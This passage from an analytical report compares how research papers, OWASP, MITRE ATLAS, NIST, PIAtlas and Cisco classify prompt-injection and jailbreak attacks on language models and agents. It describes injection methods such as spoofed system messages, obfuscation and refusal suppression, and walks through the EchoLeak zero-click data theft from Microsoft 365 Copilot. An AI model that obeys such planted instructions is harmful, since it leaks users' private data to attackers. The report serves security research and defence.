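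A more serious problem would be two teams inventing the same attack and giving it different names. The authors came closest to testing for this when they reviewed 76 doubtful claims of novelty by hand. In 33 of these cases, several papers claimed the same attack as new, and the other 43 looked suspicious for other reasons. The authors rejected 33 claims:

- 15 were general category labels
- nine were repeats that Gemini had extracted from a single paper
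- five were rediscoveries that did not credit the earlier work
- four were naming collisions

In another 16 cases, methods in the same group proved to be different. The check was best at catching papers that used the same name, so the five rediscoveries it found among more than a thousand claims of novelty may be an undercount. If two teams had used unrelated names for one idea, their attacks would usually have landed in separate groups and raised no conflict. HiddenLayer's "refusal suppression" and CrowdStrike's "Cognitive Token Suppression" could have been missed this way.

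Hidden duplicates are most likely in the crowded categories. Sixty categories contain ten or more groups each, and the largest, for attacks that subtly alter images, contains 126. The category for GCG contains 67 groups, 27 of which their inventors presented as new. These are related attacks that kept their own names, since the 29 forms of the name "GCG" had already been merged into one group.

A crowded category can mean that researchers have given one technique many names, or that the category is too broad. Iyer and colleagues treat crowded categories as evidence of fragmented naming, but they propose splitting the largest ones. They would divide the image category by how the attacker alters the image, for example with a printed patch or with text inside the picture. If those subdivisions are sound, many of the 126 groups are different attacks. Someone would have to compare the methods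 within each category, rather than just count names, to find out how many are duplicates.

### How much is new

Iyer and colleagues also measured novelty, counting an attack as novel when a paper presents it as its own. They report that the novelty rate fell from 26.9% in late 2023, then stabilized at about 18%. The table gives their figures and the claims per paper calculated from them.

| Period | Papers with attacks | Mentions | Claims of novelty | Share of mentions | Claims per paper |
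|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| January–10 April 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

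The rate fell to 14.7% and then rose in each of the next three periods, so "stabilized" overstates how steady it was. The average for all the papers is 18.4%.

The novelty rate is the number of attacks a paper claims as new divided by the number it mentions, including every old attack it cites. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with nine others has a rate of 10%, however original its own attack is. Between late 2023 and late 2024, the average number of novelty claims per paper fell from 1.6 to 1.2, while the average number of mentions rose from about six to eight. Each change accounts for roughly half of the fall in the rate.

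Dividing by distinct attacks raises the rate to 45%, since Iyer and colleagues marked 1,133 of the 2,521 groups as novel. The number of novelty claims is almost the same, at 1,173, but each old attack now counts once instead of every time somebody cites it. Iyer and colleagues describe the 18% rate as the share of newly reported attacks that "genuinely extend the taxonomy". The rate doesn't measure this, because most mentions are not new reports and a new attack can fit into an existing category, as the 27 new relatives of GCG did.

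The choice of denominator also affects the comparison between types of attack. Methods of generating attacks have the lowest novelty rate, 11%, which the paper presents as a sign that researchers have moved from discovery to refinement. But this type includes GCG and AutoDAN, whose many citations enlarge the denominator. Dividing claims of novelty by the number of distinct groups instead gives about 55% for these methods and 47% for jailbreaks, which reverses their order.

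Claims per paper better show whether the coining of names is slowing. They have stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 since 2024, so the number of claimed new attacks has grown roughly in line with the number of papers. Some of the claims are surely false, since an error could be caught only if another source contradicted it. Gemini also missed some attacks. In 13 papers that an expert checked, it found 76 of 85, and the nine it missed were all little known. If Gemini had become worse at recognizing recently invented attacks, the novelty rate should have kept falling, but it rose.

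### From forbidden answers to hijacked tools

The subject of the research has changed more clearly than its novelty rate. Iyer and colleagues divided attacks by what the attacker wants. An attack counts as a safety bypass if the model only has to write something harmful, such as malware, and as tool hijacking if the model has to act, for example by running the malware or sending a file. Safety bypasses fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while tool hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. The remaining attacks steal information or disrupt a service. All four types grew in absolute numbers, so researchers did not abandon safety bypasses.

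The collection has only 42 papers with attacks from late 2023, so the starting point is weak. But other reviews also show rapid growth in research on agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers systems such as robots, lists one attack from 2023, five from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from 2026 up to mid-August. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 39 papers, most of them from the latest year, into 17 categories.

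These reviews searched only for work on agents, so they can't confirm that agents take up a larger share of all attack research. But they make it unlikely that the shift is limited to one collection. The timing fits the idea that new products create new routes of attack, though researchers may also have followed funding and attention to agents.

### The papers that are missing

Iyer and colleagues took their papers from Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a public collection run by a company that makes tools for testing AI applications. Promptfoo says that people review each entry before publication and that recent papers may be missing, but it doesn't publish its criteria for including a paper. The database also adds names of its own. For example, its entry for an attack originally called "Hiding Intention by Learning from LLMs" is titled "Helpfulness-Oriented Jailbreak via Learning". Such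 titles should not have inflated the count, because Gemini worked from the papers themselves.

Iyer and colleagues' collection is a small sample, with 422 papers containing attacks up to June 2025. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, used software to find papers on the limitations of language models and sort them by topic. One of their two sorting methods put about 1,950 of 12,261 arXiv papers (15.9%) under security, counting papers up to March 2025. The comparison is rough because a security paper need not describe an attack, and Kostikova and colleagues did not search arXiv's cryptography and security section directly. Iyer and colleagues cite *LLLMs* for the claim that there are already more than ten thousand papers on LLM security, but that figure covers papers on every limitation, including faulty reasoning and social bias.

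The number of attack names has grown partly because research on the limitations of language models has grown. Kostikova and colleagues found that papers on these limitations grew more than 28-fold as a share of the arXiv papers they collected between 2022 and early 2025. With their other sorting method, security's share of the arXiv papers on limitations rose only from about 9% to 11% over the same period, so security research grew mainly because research on limitations grew as a whole.

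Iyer and colleagues checked whether their small sample was representative by comparing it with the references in an independent survey. Their collection had only eight of the survey's 26 attack papers that belonged in it, but the tree included all the techniques from the other 18 because papers in the collection cited them. That is good evidence that the tree includes well-known techniques, but it can't show how many obscure ones are missing, since the papers in a survey's references have all been cited at least once. The sample also leans heavily toward recent work. A third of the 932 papers date from 2026 and only three from the first half of 2023, when many of the basic names were new.

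The collection contains only papers in English and no company blogs, so it misses the websites where "prompt injection", "lethal trifecta" and "tool poisoning" began. Such names can enter the count only after an academic repeats them, and by then someone else may have received the credit. Iyer and colleagues checked 100 of the origins that Gemini had recorded for older attacks and found 14 wrong. Many of those attacks came from online communities, but Gemini had credited the first academic paper to study them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) addressed this gap by separately checking OWASP's and MITRE's lists for terms that had not yet reached peer-reviewed papers.

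## How the main frameworks changed between editions

Researchers can coin names without limit, but the editors of a shared list must choose which to include, so changes between editions help show whether the field is settling. If it is, most categories should survive each revision, and the frameworks should adopt each other's categories instead of writing their own. The record is mixed. OWASP's category names have become much more stable, but their meanings have not, and OWASP has started additional lists. ATLAS is still growing quickly. NIST's taxonomy has changed little, but its use of "prompt injection" has diverged from OWASP's.

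### OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications

Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project, began collecting papers and blog posts about LLM security in spring 2023. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he recalls giving ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asking it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. The list's length was so set before anyone knew how many categories the subject needed. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time.

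According to OWASP (2023), a team that grew to nearly 500 experts wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten. A draft that OWASP (2023) published on 1 July included "Permission Issues", a category about plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to other software. By October the editors had dropped that category and added "Model Theft". The draft also treated insecure output handling, in which an application passes the model's output to other software without checking it, as a type of prompt injection, but the October version made it a separate fault. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) mentions 35 suggestions from the community and clearer distinctions between related risks.

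The table shows each category's rank in that October version and in the latest edition, which OWASP dates 3 August 2026. It draws on a comparison by Respan (2026), a company that tests AI agents. The 2026 ranks match those in an article that SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection | Kept |
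| 2 Insecure Output Handling | 5 Improper Output Handling | 10 Improper Output Handling | Renamed in 2025, moved twice |
| 3 Training Data Poisoning | 4 Data and Model Poisoning | 5 Data and Model Poisoning | Renamed in 2025, moved twice |
| 4 Model Denial of Service | 10 Unbounded Consumption | 6 Unbounded Consumption | Renamed in 2025, moved twice |
| 5 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 Supply Chain | 4 Supply Chain | Name shortened in 2025, moved twice |
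| 6 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Kept, moved in 2025 |
| 7 Insecure Plugin Design | – | – | Dropped in 2025, contents split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain |
| 8 Excessive Agency | 6 Excessive Agency | 3 Excessive Agency | Kept, moved twice |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | 7 Misinformation | Renamed in 2025, moved in 2026 |
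| 10 Model Theft | – | – | Merged into Unbounded Consumption in 2025 |
| – | 7 System Prompt Leakage | 8 Hidden Context Exposure | Added in 2025, renamed and moved in 2026 |
| – | 8 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Added in 2025, moved in 2026 |

Only three of the ten names from 2023 survived unchanged in the 2025 edition. Five more entries continued under new names, so eight of the ten had a recognizable successor. A stricter count might be seven, because Overreliance concerned people who trusted the model too much, whereas Misinformation concerns the output itself. All ten 2025 entries survived in the 2026 edition, nine of them under the same names. The second revision changed far fewer names even though it came almost 21 months after the previous edition, compared with 13 months for the first. Two revisions are too few to establish a trend.

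Most changes in OWASP's 2025 edition followed changes in products. Many developers had adopted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. The search usually compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text. OWASP (2024) added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses because its community wanted guidance on these systems. It added System Prompt Leakage after attackers extracted prompts that developers had assumed were secret. It also replaced denial of service with Unbounded Consumption, to cover unexpected bills as well as overloaded systems.

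In 2026, OWASP also put four candidates for new entries into existing ones: instructions hidden in images or audio, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that removes a model's safety behaviour, downloaded models passed off as something else, and insecure code from coding assistants. According to Respan, OWASP did this because thin new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it.

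Comparing only the names would therefore miss much of the change, because at least five of the ten entries cover more than they did in 2025. Even Prompt Injection, the only entry to keep both its name and its rank since 2023, has changed in meaning. The 2023 definition required an attacker, but the 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, also includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to Respan, the input need not come from a user at all. Willison's "accidental" injection, in which harmless documentation made a chatbot answer as a gerbil, would now seem to be an ordinary case of prompt injection.

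OWASP's identifiers are less stable than its names because each identifier is a rank with a prefix. LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Only LLM01 has referred to the same category in all three editions. A company that labelled its security tests with these numbers in 2025 must relabel most of them or write the year beside each one, as Respan recommends.

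Outdated and incorrect versions of the OWASP list add to the confusion. DeepStrike (2026), a security testing company, found that OWASP's main page still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026. Cyber Security News published the 2026 list with Unbounded Consumption last instead of sixth.

### A second list for agents

The original list also stayed stable because OWASP could put new material in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It published that list in December 2025, with entries such as "Agent Goal Hijack", "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Rogue Agents".

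According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application. The agentic list applies once the model can act, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to trigger events in other systems. A program that summarizes customer reviews for a shop's website would come under the LLM list. If it could also issue refunds and remember past customers, it would come under the agentic list.

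The split makes practical sense because an agent's security depends heavily on what it has permission to do. Its builders need advice about accounts, approvals and spending limits that would be irrelevant to a simple summarizer, and a single list of ten would have had little room to cover both kinds of system.

But the first list already included risks that cross this boundary. In one of OWASP's 2023 examples, hidden instructions on a web page lead a model to delete the user's emails through a plugin, which makes the model an actor by the later definition. Excessive Agency, which concerns models with too many permissions or too much freedom to act, also stayed on the LLM list and rose to third place. Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the line between the lists, and that OWASP advises people to read both.

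OWASP's categories look less settled when counted across all its lists. In 2023 there was one list of ten entries. By September 2026, OWASP's crosswalk drew on four lists with 51 entries in total. Some entries surely overlap, so the number of distinct risks has grown less than fivefold, but a security team may now have to learn about five times as many labels.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS has no fixed length, so its editors can add an attack without merging or removing another. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations released in October 2020, and it took its present name in June 2021. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists updates in three or four months of each year from 2021 to 2024, and in five months of 2025 up to October. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE switched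 to monthly releases in 2026.

The next table compares MITRE's figures for version 5.0.0 with those for version 5.4.0 in a guide called *MITRE ATLAS* (2026).

| | Version 5.0.0, September 2025 | Version 5.4.0, February 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 | 7% |
| Techniques | 66 | 84 | 27% |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 56 | 22% |
| Countermeasures | 26 | 32 | 23% |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 | 27% |

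Techniques and sub-techniques together rose 25% in five months, from 112 to 140. The February figures may be slightly too low, because Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* already gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November, and later releases added more. Another guide, *MITRE ATLAS*, notes that recent counts come mainly from Vectra, a security company, and not from MITRE's own change log. The growth itself is not in doubt. Cunningham and Dotter of MITRE report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that finished a phase of work in April 2026, equal to about a third of the February total.

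Much of the growth concerns agents. In February 2026, an investigation into attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, identified seven techniques that were new to ATLAS. ATLAS version 5.4.0 added "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", ten months after Invariant Labs had named tool poisoning. The same version added "Escape to Host", in which an attacker uses an agent's tool to break out of the closed environment where it runs. MITRE reused that name from an ATT&CK technique for conventional intrusions.

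MITRE also renames techniques to keep up with products. In version 5.0.0 it changed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", ten months after OWASP dropped its own plugin category. The two organisations converged on this small point because the industry had begun talking about tools instead of plugins.

Version 5.0.0 introduced the maturity labels in a field called "technique maturity". "Feasible" means researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Since 2026, visitors to the ATLAS site have been able to filter techniques by maturity. The filter makes a long catalogue easier to use, so MITRE has less reason to keep it short.

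### How Zenity's techniques entered ATLAS

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, already had its own matrix of attacks on them when it worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in ATLAS version 5.0.0. MITRE's notes list seven new techniques and eight sub-techniques, though Vectra counts 14 in all. They cover several stages of an attack, with separate entries for discovering how an agent is configured, planting false material in its memory and using one of its tools to send data out.

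This is the clearest case of convergence in the history of these frameworks. Zenity's knowledge became part of a public catalogue, with identifiers that anybody can cite, including its competitors. The entries have descriptive names, such as "Data from AI Services", which are less useful for advertising but easier to understand.

However, some companies that contribute to shared lists also keep their own. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter thanked CrowdStrike and 15 other organisations for their work on ATLAS. Two months later, CrowdStrike was advertising its own list of more than 200 prompt injection techniques. HiddenLayer was among the first sponsors of OWASP's project in November 2024 and published a separate taxonomy in June 2025. Palo Alto Networks was also among those sponsors, and its researchers later built the tree of 507 categories for attacks described in research papers.

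A shared list may be too general for a company that has to detect particular prompts, as HiddenLayer argued. A company also can't advertise a public category as its own discovery. Shared lists can therefore absorb companies' categories without reducing how many new ones companies coin.

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST published its taxonomy in January 2024. The March 2025 revision, still the latest edition, kept the same three classes of attack on predictive models such as image classifiers: evasion (fooling a trained model), poisoning (corrupting its training), and attacks on privacy.

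For generative models, the 2024 edition had three main groups: supply-chain attacks, direct prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition kept all three but renamed the second "direct prompting attacks", where it now places jailbreaks. It also renamed the attacker goal "abuse" to "misuse enablement" and added a section on agent security.

NIST kept every main class when it revised its scheme, which makes the scheme the most stable of the three. But NIST has revised it only once, 14 months after the first edition and before most of the research on agents appeared. Its classes are also much broader than those of ATLAS, so a new attack is less likely to require a new class.

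The boundaries that NIST and OWASP draw around prompt injection, the field's best-known category, have moved further apart. The change to "direct prompting attacks" brings NIST closer to Willison, who had objected to NIST's classification of jailbreaking as prompt injection. OWASP moved in the other direction when it extended prompt injection to the input of legitimate users. Both bodies still use the term and separate direct from indirect attacks, but a jailbreak that contains no untrusted text fits OWASP's latest definition of prompt injection more easily than NIST's latest headings.

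### Mappings between the frameworks

Instead of merging their categories, the organisations increasingly publish tables that link them. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list had links to other frameworks under each entry. The 2026 edition replaced them with a single appendix that maps the ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti names them:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, AI 600-1
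- OWASP's agentic list, its data security list and its scoring system for AI vulnerabilities
- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

The nine frameworks in the appendix do not include NIST's attack taxonomy. The two NIST documents listed there are guides to managing risk, and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is a set of controls. Only ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE and OWASP's other two lists classify attacks, weaknesses or risks in a way that allows direct comparison with the Top 10. Three of the nine frameworks are OWASP's own, so part of the appendix helps readers navigate lists that OWASP created.

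OWASP tied each mapping to a particular version of the other framework. This keeps the references accurate, since a link to version 5.4.0 of ATLAS will still make sense after MITRE has changed the entry. But the links go out of date quickly when one of the frameworks has a new release every month. OWASP would have less need for this precaution if it expected the categories to settle soon.

The Industry Framework Crosswalk has a wider scope. In the spring of 2026 it covered 20 frameworks and three OWASP lists, according to its creator, Guilherme Junior, in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*. By September it had added five frameworks and a fourth list. That makes 1,275 combinations of entry and framework, and a new edition of any framework could affect dozens of them. Many of the frameworks are laws or general security standards, such as the EU AI Act, which nobody expects to adopt a taxonomy of attacks.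 The growing number of frameworks is therefore weak evidence that attack taxonomies are diverging, and the growing number of OWASP lists is better evidence.

Guilherme Junior says the crosswalk is meant to help companies that use AI follow the many sets of rules that apply to them, because no other single document showed which security controls applied to which risks. The standards differ, so a bank, for instance, needs help finding the controls for prompt injection in each standard it has to meet. It could look up prompt injection in the crosswalk and find the relevant controls for each one.

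Mappings can still encourage some convergence. An editor trying to link two categories has to read both definitions closely and may notice a gap. The links also spread identifiers from one scheme to another. By early 2026, all ten categories on OWASP's agentic list had at least one link to ATLAS, though a link doesn't make two categories equivalent.

On balance, these mappings mainly help organisations manage without convergence. They may even slow it down, because a good mapping lets each organisation keep its own categories with little inconvenience to its readers. Stronger evidence of convergence would be an organisation replacing one of its own categories with another organisation's definition and identifier. MITRE came close when it reused "Escape to Host" from ATT&CK, but MITRE runs both catalogues. Zenity's techniques did move from one organisation to another, but they were added directly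 to ATLAS, without a mapping.

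## What side-by-side comparisons of the taxonomies find

A mapping usually links one organisation's list to a few others, but Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes in the paper that introduced PIAtlas. They looked for every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injections and jailbreaks from 2022 to September 2026, and copied out 1,488 categories from those 44. They judged that 779 of the categories describe, at least partly, how the text of an attack is built. The other 709 describe something else, such as how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, or which stage of an operation the attack belongs to.

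Much of the apparent disagreement between the lists comes from this difference in subject. The exact split matters less, because longer lists have more influence on it. A scheme by the security company Arcanum, for example, contributes 27 "intents" and 12 "inputs", none of which describe how a text is built. Damianakis and Psounis also left out schemes that don't classify attack text at all, such as OWASP's agentic list. Including those would have raised the share of categories that don't describe how a text is built.

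### The six classes of PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis kept one request fixed, that an email assistant send the meeting notes to an outside address, and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, a simplified account of its behaviour rather than its internal structure. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each attack class covers the ways of changing one part.

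| Class | What the attacker changes | In the meeting-notes example | Type of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The email orders the assistant to send the notes, or cancels its earlier instructions | Training the model to rank instructions by source |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The order has the format of a system message or a tool's output | Separating outside text from the rest of the input |
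| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | The order is in code or a rare language | Decoding text before checking it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The email claims that a manager has approved the request | Checking authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | The email says the assistant is in a test, so sending the notes is harmless | Limiting the roles the model will adopt |
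| Output coercion | The form of the response | The email forbids the assistant to refuse or ask questions | Checking the model's output |

The classes apply to pieces of text, so one email can belong to several. Small differences in form can change the class. Claiming a manager's authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, but making the same claim inside a fake system tag is structural spoofing. The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

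PIAtlas also has written rules for changing the number of classes. A new class must meet four conditions:

- It works by changing a part of the text that no existing class covers.
- It doesn't fit as a technique within an existing class.
- It appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- A different type of defence targets it.

Two classes would merge if models turned out to handle both parts of the text in a single decision, or if every technique in one class could move to the other without changing how it works. These rules are useful because they specify in advance what evidence would count against the scheme.

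### Shared names and different boundaries

All 44 schemes include something about how attacks are built, but Damianakis and Psounis found that no two divide the subject in the same way. For example, at least five use the word "virtualization", but its meaning varies, so comparing the schemes by category name would overstate how much they agree. In one, it means putting the request inside a story. In HackAPrompt's list, it means giving the model a role, sometimes gradually over several prompts. A third scheme also includes "developer mode", in which the user tells the model that its restrictions are off.

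Structural spoofing, by contrast, is common in attacks, but most schemes have no name for it. About three-quarters of the sampled attacks in one competition used it, yet only eight of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis describe in a detailed table have a category for it. Those eight include ATLAS but not NIST or OWASP. Part of the gap comes from scope, since at least six of the 29 schemes cover only jailbreaks, so there was less reason for them to cover forged tool results.

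This is good evidence that the schemes draw different boundaries, but it can't show whether they are converging or diverging, because Damianakis and Psounis did not test whether later schemes agree with each other more than earlier ones do.

The extracts contain a few dated examples of names spreading. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. One was "competing objectives", where a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe. The other was "mismatched generalization", where safety training doesn't cover a form of text the model can still read. NIST's 2025 taxonomy uses both terms, along with "prefix injection", "refusal suppression" and "style injection", which also appear in the 2023 paper.

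"Payload splitting", in which the attacker divides a request into harmless-looking parts, appears in at least eight schemes. Damianakis and Psounis placed it under the same technique each time. In these examples, the names of particular tricks have converged more than the broader categories that contain them.

### Are six classes enough?

Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 categories needed a seventh class, which they treat as evidence, though not proof, that six are enough. If they are right, the schemes describe the same few kinds of trick in different words.

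The result is weaker than it sounds, because Damianakis and Psounis could put a category that seemed not to fit into a broad class, or set it aside as concerning something other than how the text is built. Instruction manipulation is especially broad. Every injection contains an instruction, so any injection that matches no other class belongs there by default. A new mechanism would be found only if somebody examined the injections in that class and noticed that some worked differently.

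Some of the placements were also loose. Arcanum's "techniques" heading could fall into any of the six classes, depending on the technique, and HiddenLayer's "cognitive manipulation" could fall into five. Placing categories this broad doesn't show whether a scheme is complete.

For several other categories, Damianakis and Psounis recorded only a "closest match". One is the strategy of telling an agent to act silently, which they placed under output coercion. But their own rules treat an instruction to hide an action from the user as part of the attacker's request, and PIAtlas is supposed to leave that request out.

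The rules for new classes also favour the existing six. Attacks that worked through a seventh part of the text would use a new mechanism, but the fourth condition would rule out a new class for them if an existing type of defence already targeted them.

Damianakis and Psounis designed the classes, wrote the boundary rules and did the mapping themselves. They also drew on published attacks when choosing the classes, so the published categories are not a fully independent test. They admit that other numbers of classes are possible, and that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense. In a stronger test, people who had not worked on PIAtlas would map the 1,488 categories and could answer "none of these".

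The narrower techniques are better evidence of a common core than the classes are. Eight schemes include payload splitting and at least six include refusal suppression, and neither category is so broad that almost any attack would fit it. The schemes seem to share many individual techniques but disagree on how to group them.

### EchoLeak in six schemes

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how these differences affect a single case. The attacker's email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's classifier missed it. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the email presented the instructions as routine steps and asked the reader, "for compliance", not to mention it. Copilot retrieved the email without the user clicking anything. Its reply included an image whose address was in a format that Microsoft's link filter overlooked, and the request for that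 image carried the data out.

Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, named the method behind it "LLM Scope Violation". *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes it as a new exploitation technique that might work on other chatbots and agents. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

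The term "scope violation" soon acquired a second meaning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* repeated it as the name of an attack technique, but the United Nations University's *the silent threat lurking in microsoft 365 copilot* used it for a new class of security flaw in the product. Information Security Buzz contrasted scope violation with "traditional prompt injection", whose commands it described as easy to identify.

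The table shows where EchoLeak belongs in six schemes, none of which has a category called "scope violation". One scheme, the promptware kill chain (2026) by Brodt, Schneier and two colleagues, divides attacks into seven stages. Damianakis and Psounis placed EchoLeak in PIAtlas themselves, and the CWE numbers come from public databases. Reddy and Gujral connect EchoLeak to OWASP's first entry. The remaining placements come from applying each scheme's categories to the attack.

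| Scheme | Main question | Place of EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | What is the risk? | Prompt Injection (LLM01), and also Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) |
| MITRE ATLAS | What did the attacker do at each step? | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), LLM data leakage, LLM response rendering |
| NIST | What did the attacker want, and through what access? | Privacy compromise through indirect prompt injection |
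| CWE | What was wrong with the product? | CWE-74 in one database and CWE-77 in another |
| Promptware kill chain | How far did the attack get? | Initial access, then actions on objective |
| PIAtlas | How was the text built? | Instruction manipulation and social engineering |

Most of these labels describe different aspects of the attack, so an investigator could record nearly all of them without contradiction. The taxonomies also differ in the details they preserve. PIAtlas records the misleading mention of compliance but not the route through the image, which it treats as delivery. ATLAS has a technique for the image route but nothing as specific for the compliance claim.

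Two labels conflict only if they describe the same aspect of a flaw. The two CWE numbers conflict only mildly, because CWE-77 (command injection) is a subtype of CWE-74. Microsoft's description, "AI command injection", fits the narrower CWE-77. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft had classified the flaw as information disclosure, which is compatible with command injection because disclosure is the effect and injection is the cause.

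Sources disagree more sharply over whether EchoLeak was a prompt injection. Willison says it was, as do Reddy and Gujral, and they have the better case. Untrusted text in an email overrode what the application was meant to do and what its user wanted, which is what "prompt injection" means. It makes no difference that the instructions were hard to spot. "Scope violation" fairly describes the boundary that failed, but that failure was the result of the injection, so the term is not an alternative to "prompt injection".

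The sources also disagree about what was new. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. But Damianakis and Psounis list an attack on Slack's AI assistant that the security company PromptArmor disclosed in August 2024, about ten months before EchoLeak became public. The Slack attack needed the user to click a link, so EchoLeak is more plausibly the first such theft without a click than the first of any kind.

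### One attack with several NIST identifiers

NIST sorts attacks by objective, such as breaking availability, violating integrity or compromising privacy. Some methods serve more than one objective, so they appear more than once, under different identifiers. In the 2025 edition, for example, model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has one identifier as an attack on availability and another as an attack on integrity.

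The criticism of this arrangement is that two teams could report the same method under different identifiers, so counting identifiers would overestimate the number of methods. Choosing the right identifier also requires knowing what the attacker wanted, which may be unclear. EchoLeak demonstrated data theft, but a similar email could have made Copilot give false answers, which would violate integrity.

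The case for NIST's approach is that the attacker's objective can change what defenders need to look for. Poisoning a spam filter to make it useless lowers its overall accuracy, which routine tests should reveal. Poisoning it to let one sender's messages through barely changes accuracy, so defenders need a different test. Sorting by objective also lets a team responsible for keeping a service running find the threats to availability in one place.

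NIST could keep these advantages without the duplicates by giving each method one identifier and recording the objective in a separate field. It seems unlikely to do so soon. In November 2026 it published a draft successor to the taxonomy, written by Maia Hamin, a co-author of the 2025 edition. The draft's abstract still lists attackers' goals and objectives among the properties that organize the scheme.

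### Cisco's attempt to combine the lists

The networking company Cisco launched a single framework for AI security and safety in December 2025. According to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), it was needed because existing frameworks missed many of the threats facing AI tools. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Additional lists, linked to the main scheme, cover 14 threats to MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, and 22 threats to the supply chain.

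The report rates ATLAS, NIST, OWASP and industry guidelines on seven points and gives Cisco's own framework full marks on all of them. At least one of the ratings is too harsh. ATLAS gets a flat "no" on coverage of multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added a set of agent techniques three months earlier.

Cisco's scheme assigns each technique to a single objective, which avoids NIST's duplicates at that level. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several objectives. "Detection Evasion", for instance, helps with nearly every other objective but is listed under supply-chain compromise, so a reader looking for it under data theft would not find it.

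Duplicate entries reappear at the next level down. Obfuscation has separate identifiers for direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks, though an attacker could use the same encoding in all three. EchoLeak would also need two entries, one for indirect prompt injection under "Goal Hijacking" and one for data exfiltration under "Data Privacy Violations".

A more basic problem was that some identifiers in Cisco's first version had two meanings, so it could not work well as a common reference. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the body of the report and "Goal Manipulation" in its appendix, and OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one place and "Persistence" in another. Several sub-techniques also lacked definitions, so Damianakis and Psounis had to place them by name alone. Cisco announced a second version in September 2026.

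Cisco did help some existing names spread. Its list includes tool poisoning, tool shadowing and the rug pull, the three attacks that Invariant Labs had named eight months earlier. Its framework has also gained users. Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that AIUC-1, a standard meant to help companies adopt AI more securely, would put Cisco's framework into practice, so AIUC-1 may not have needed a new list of its own.

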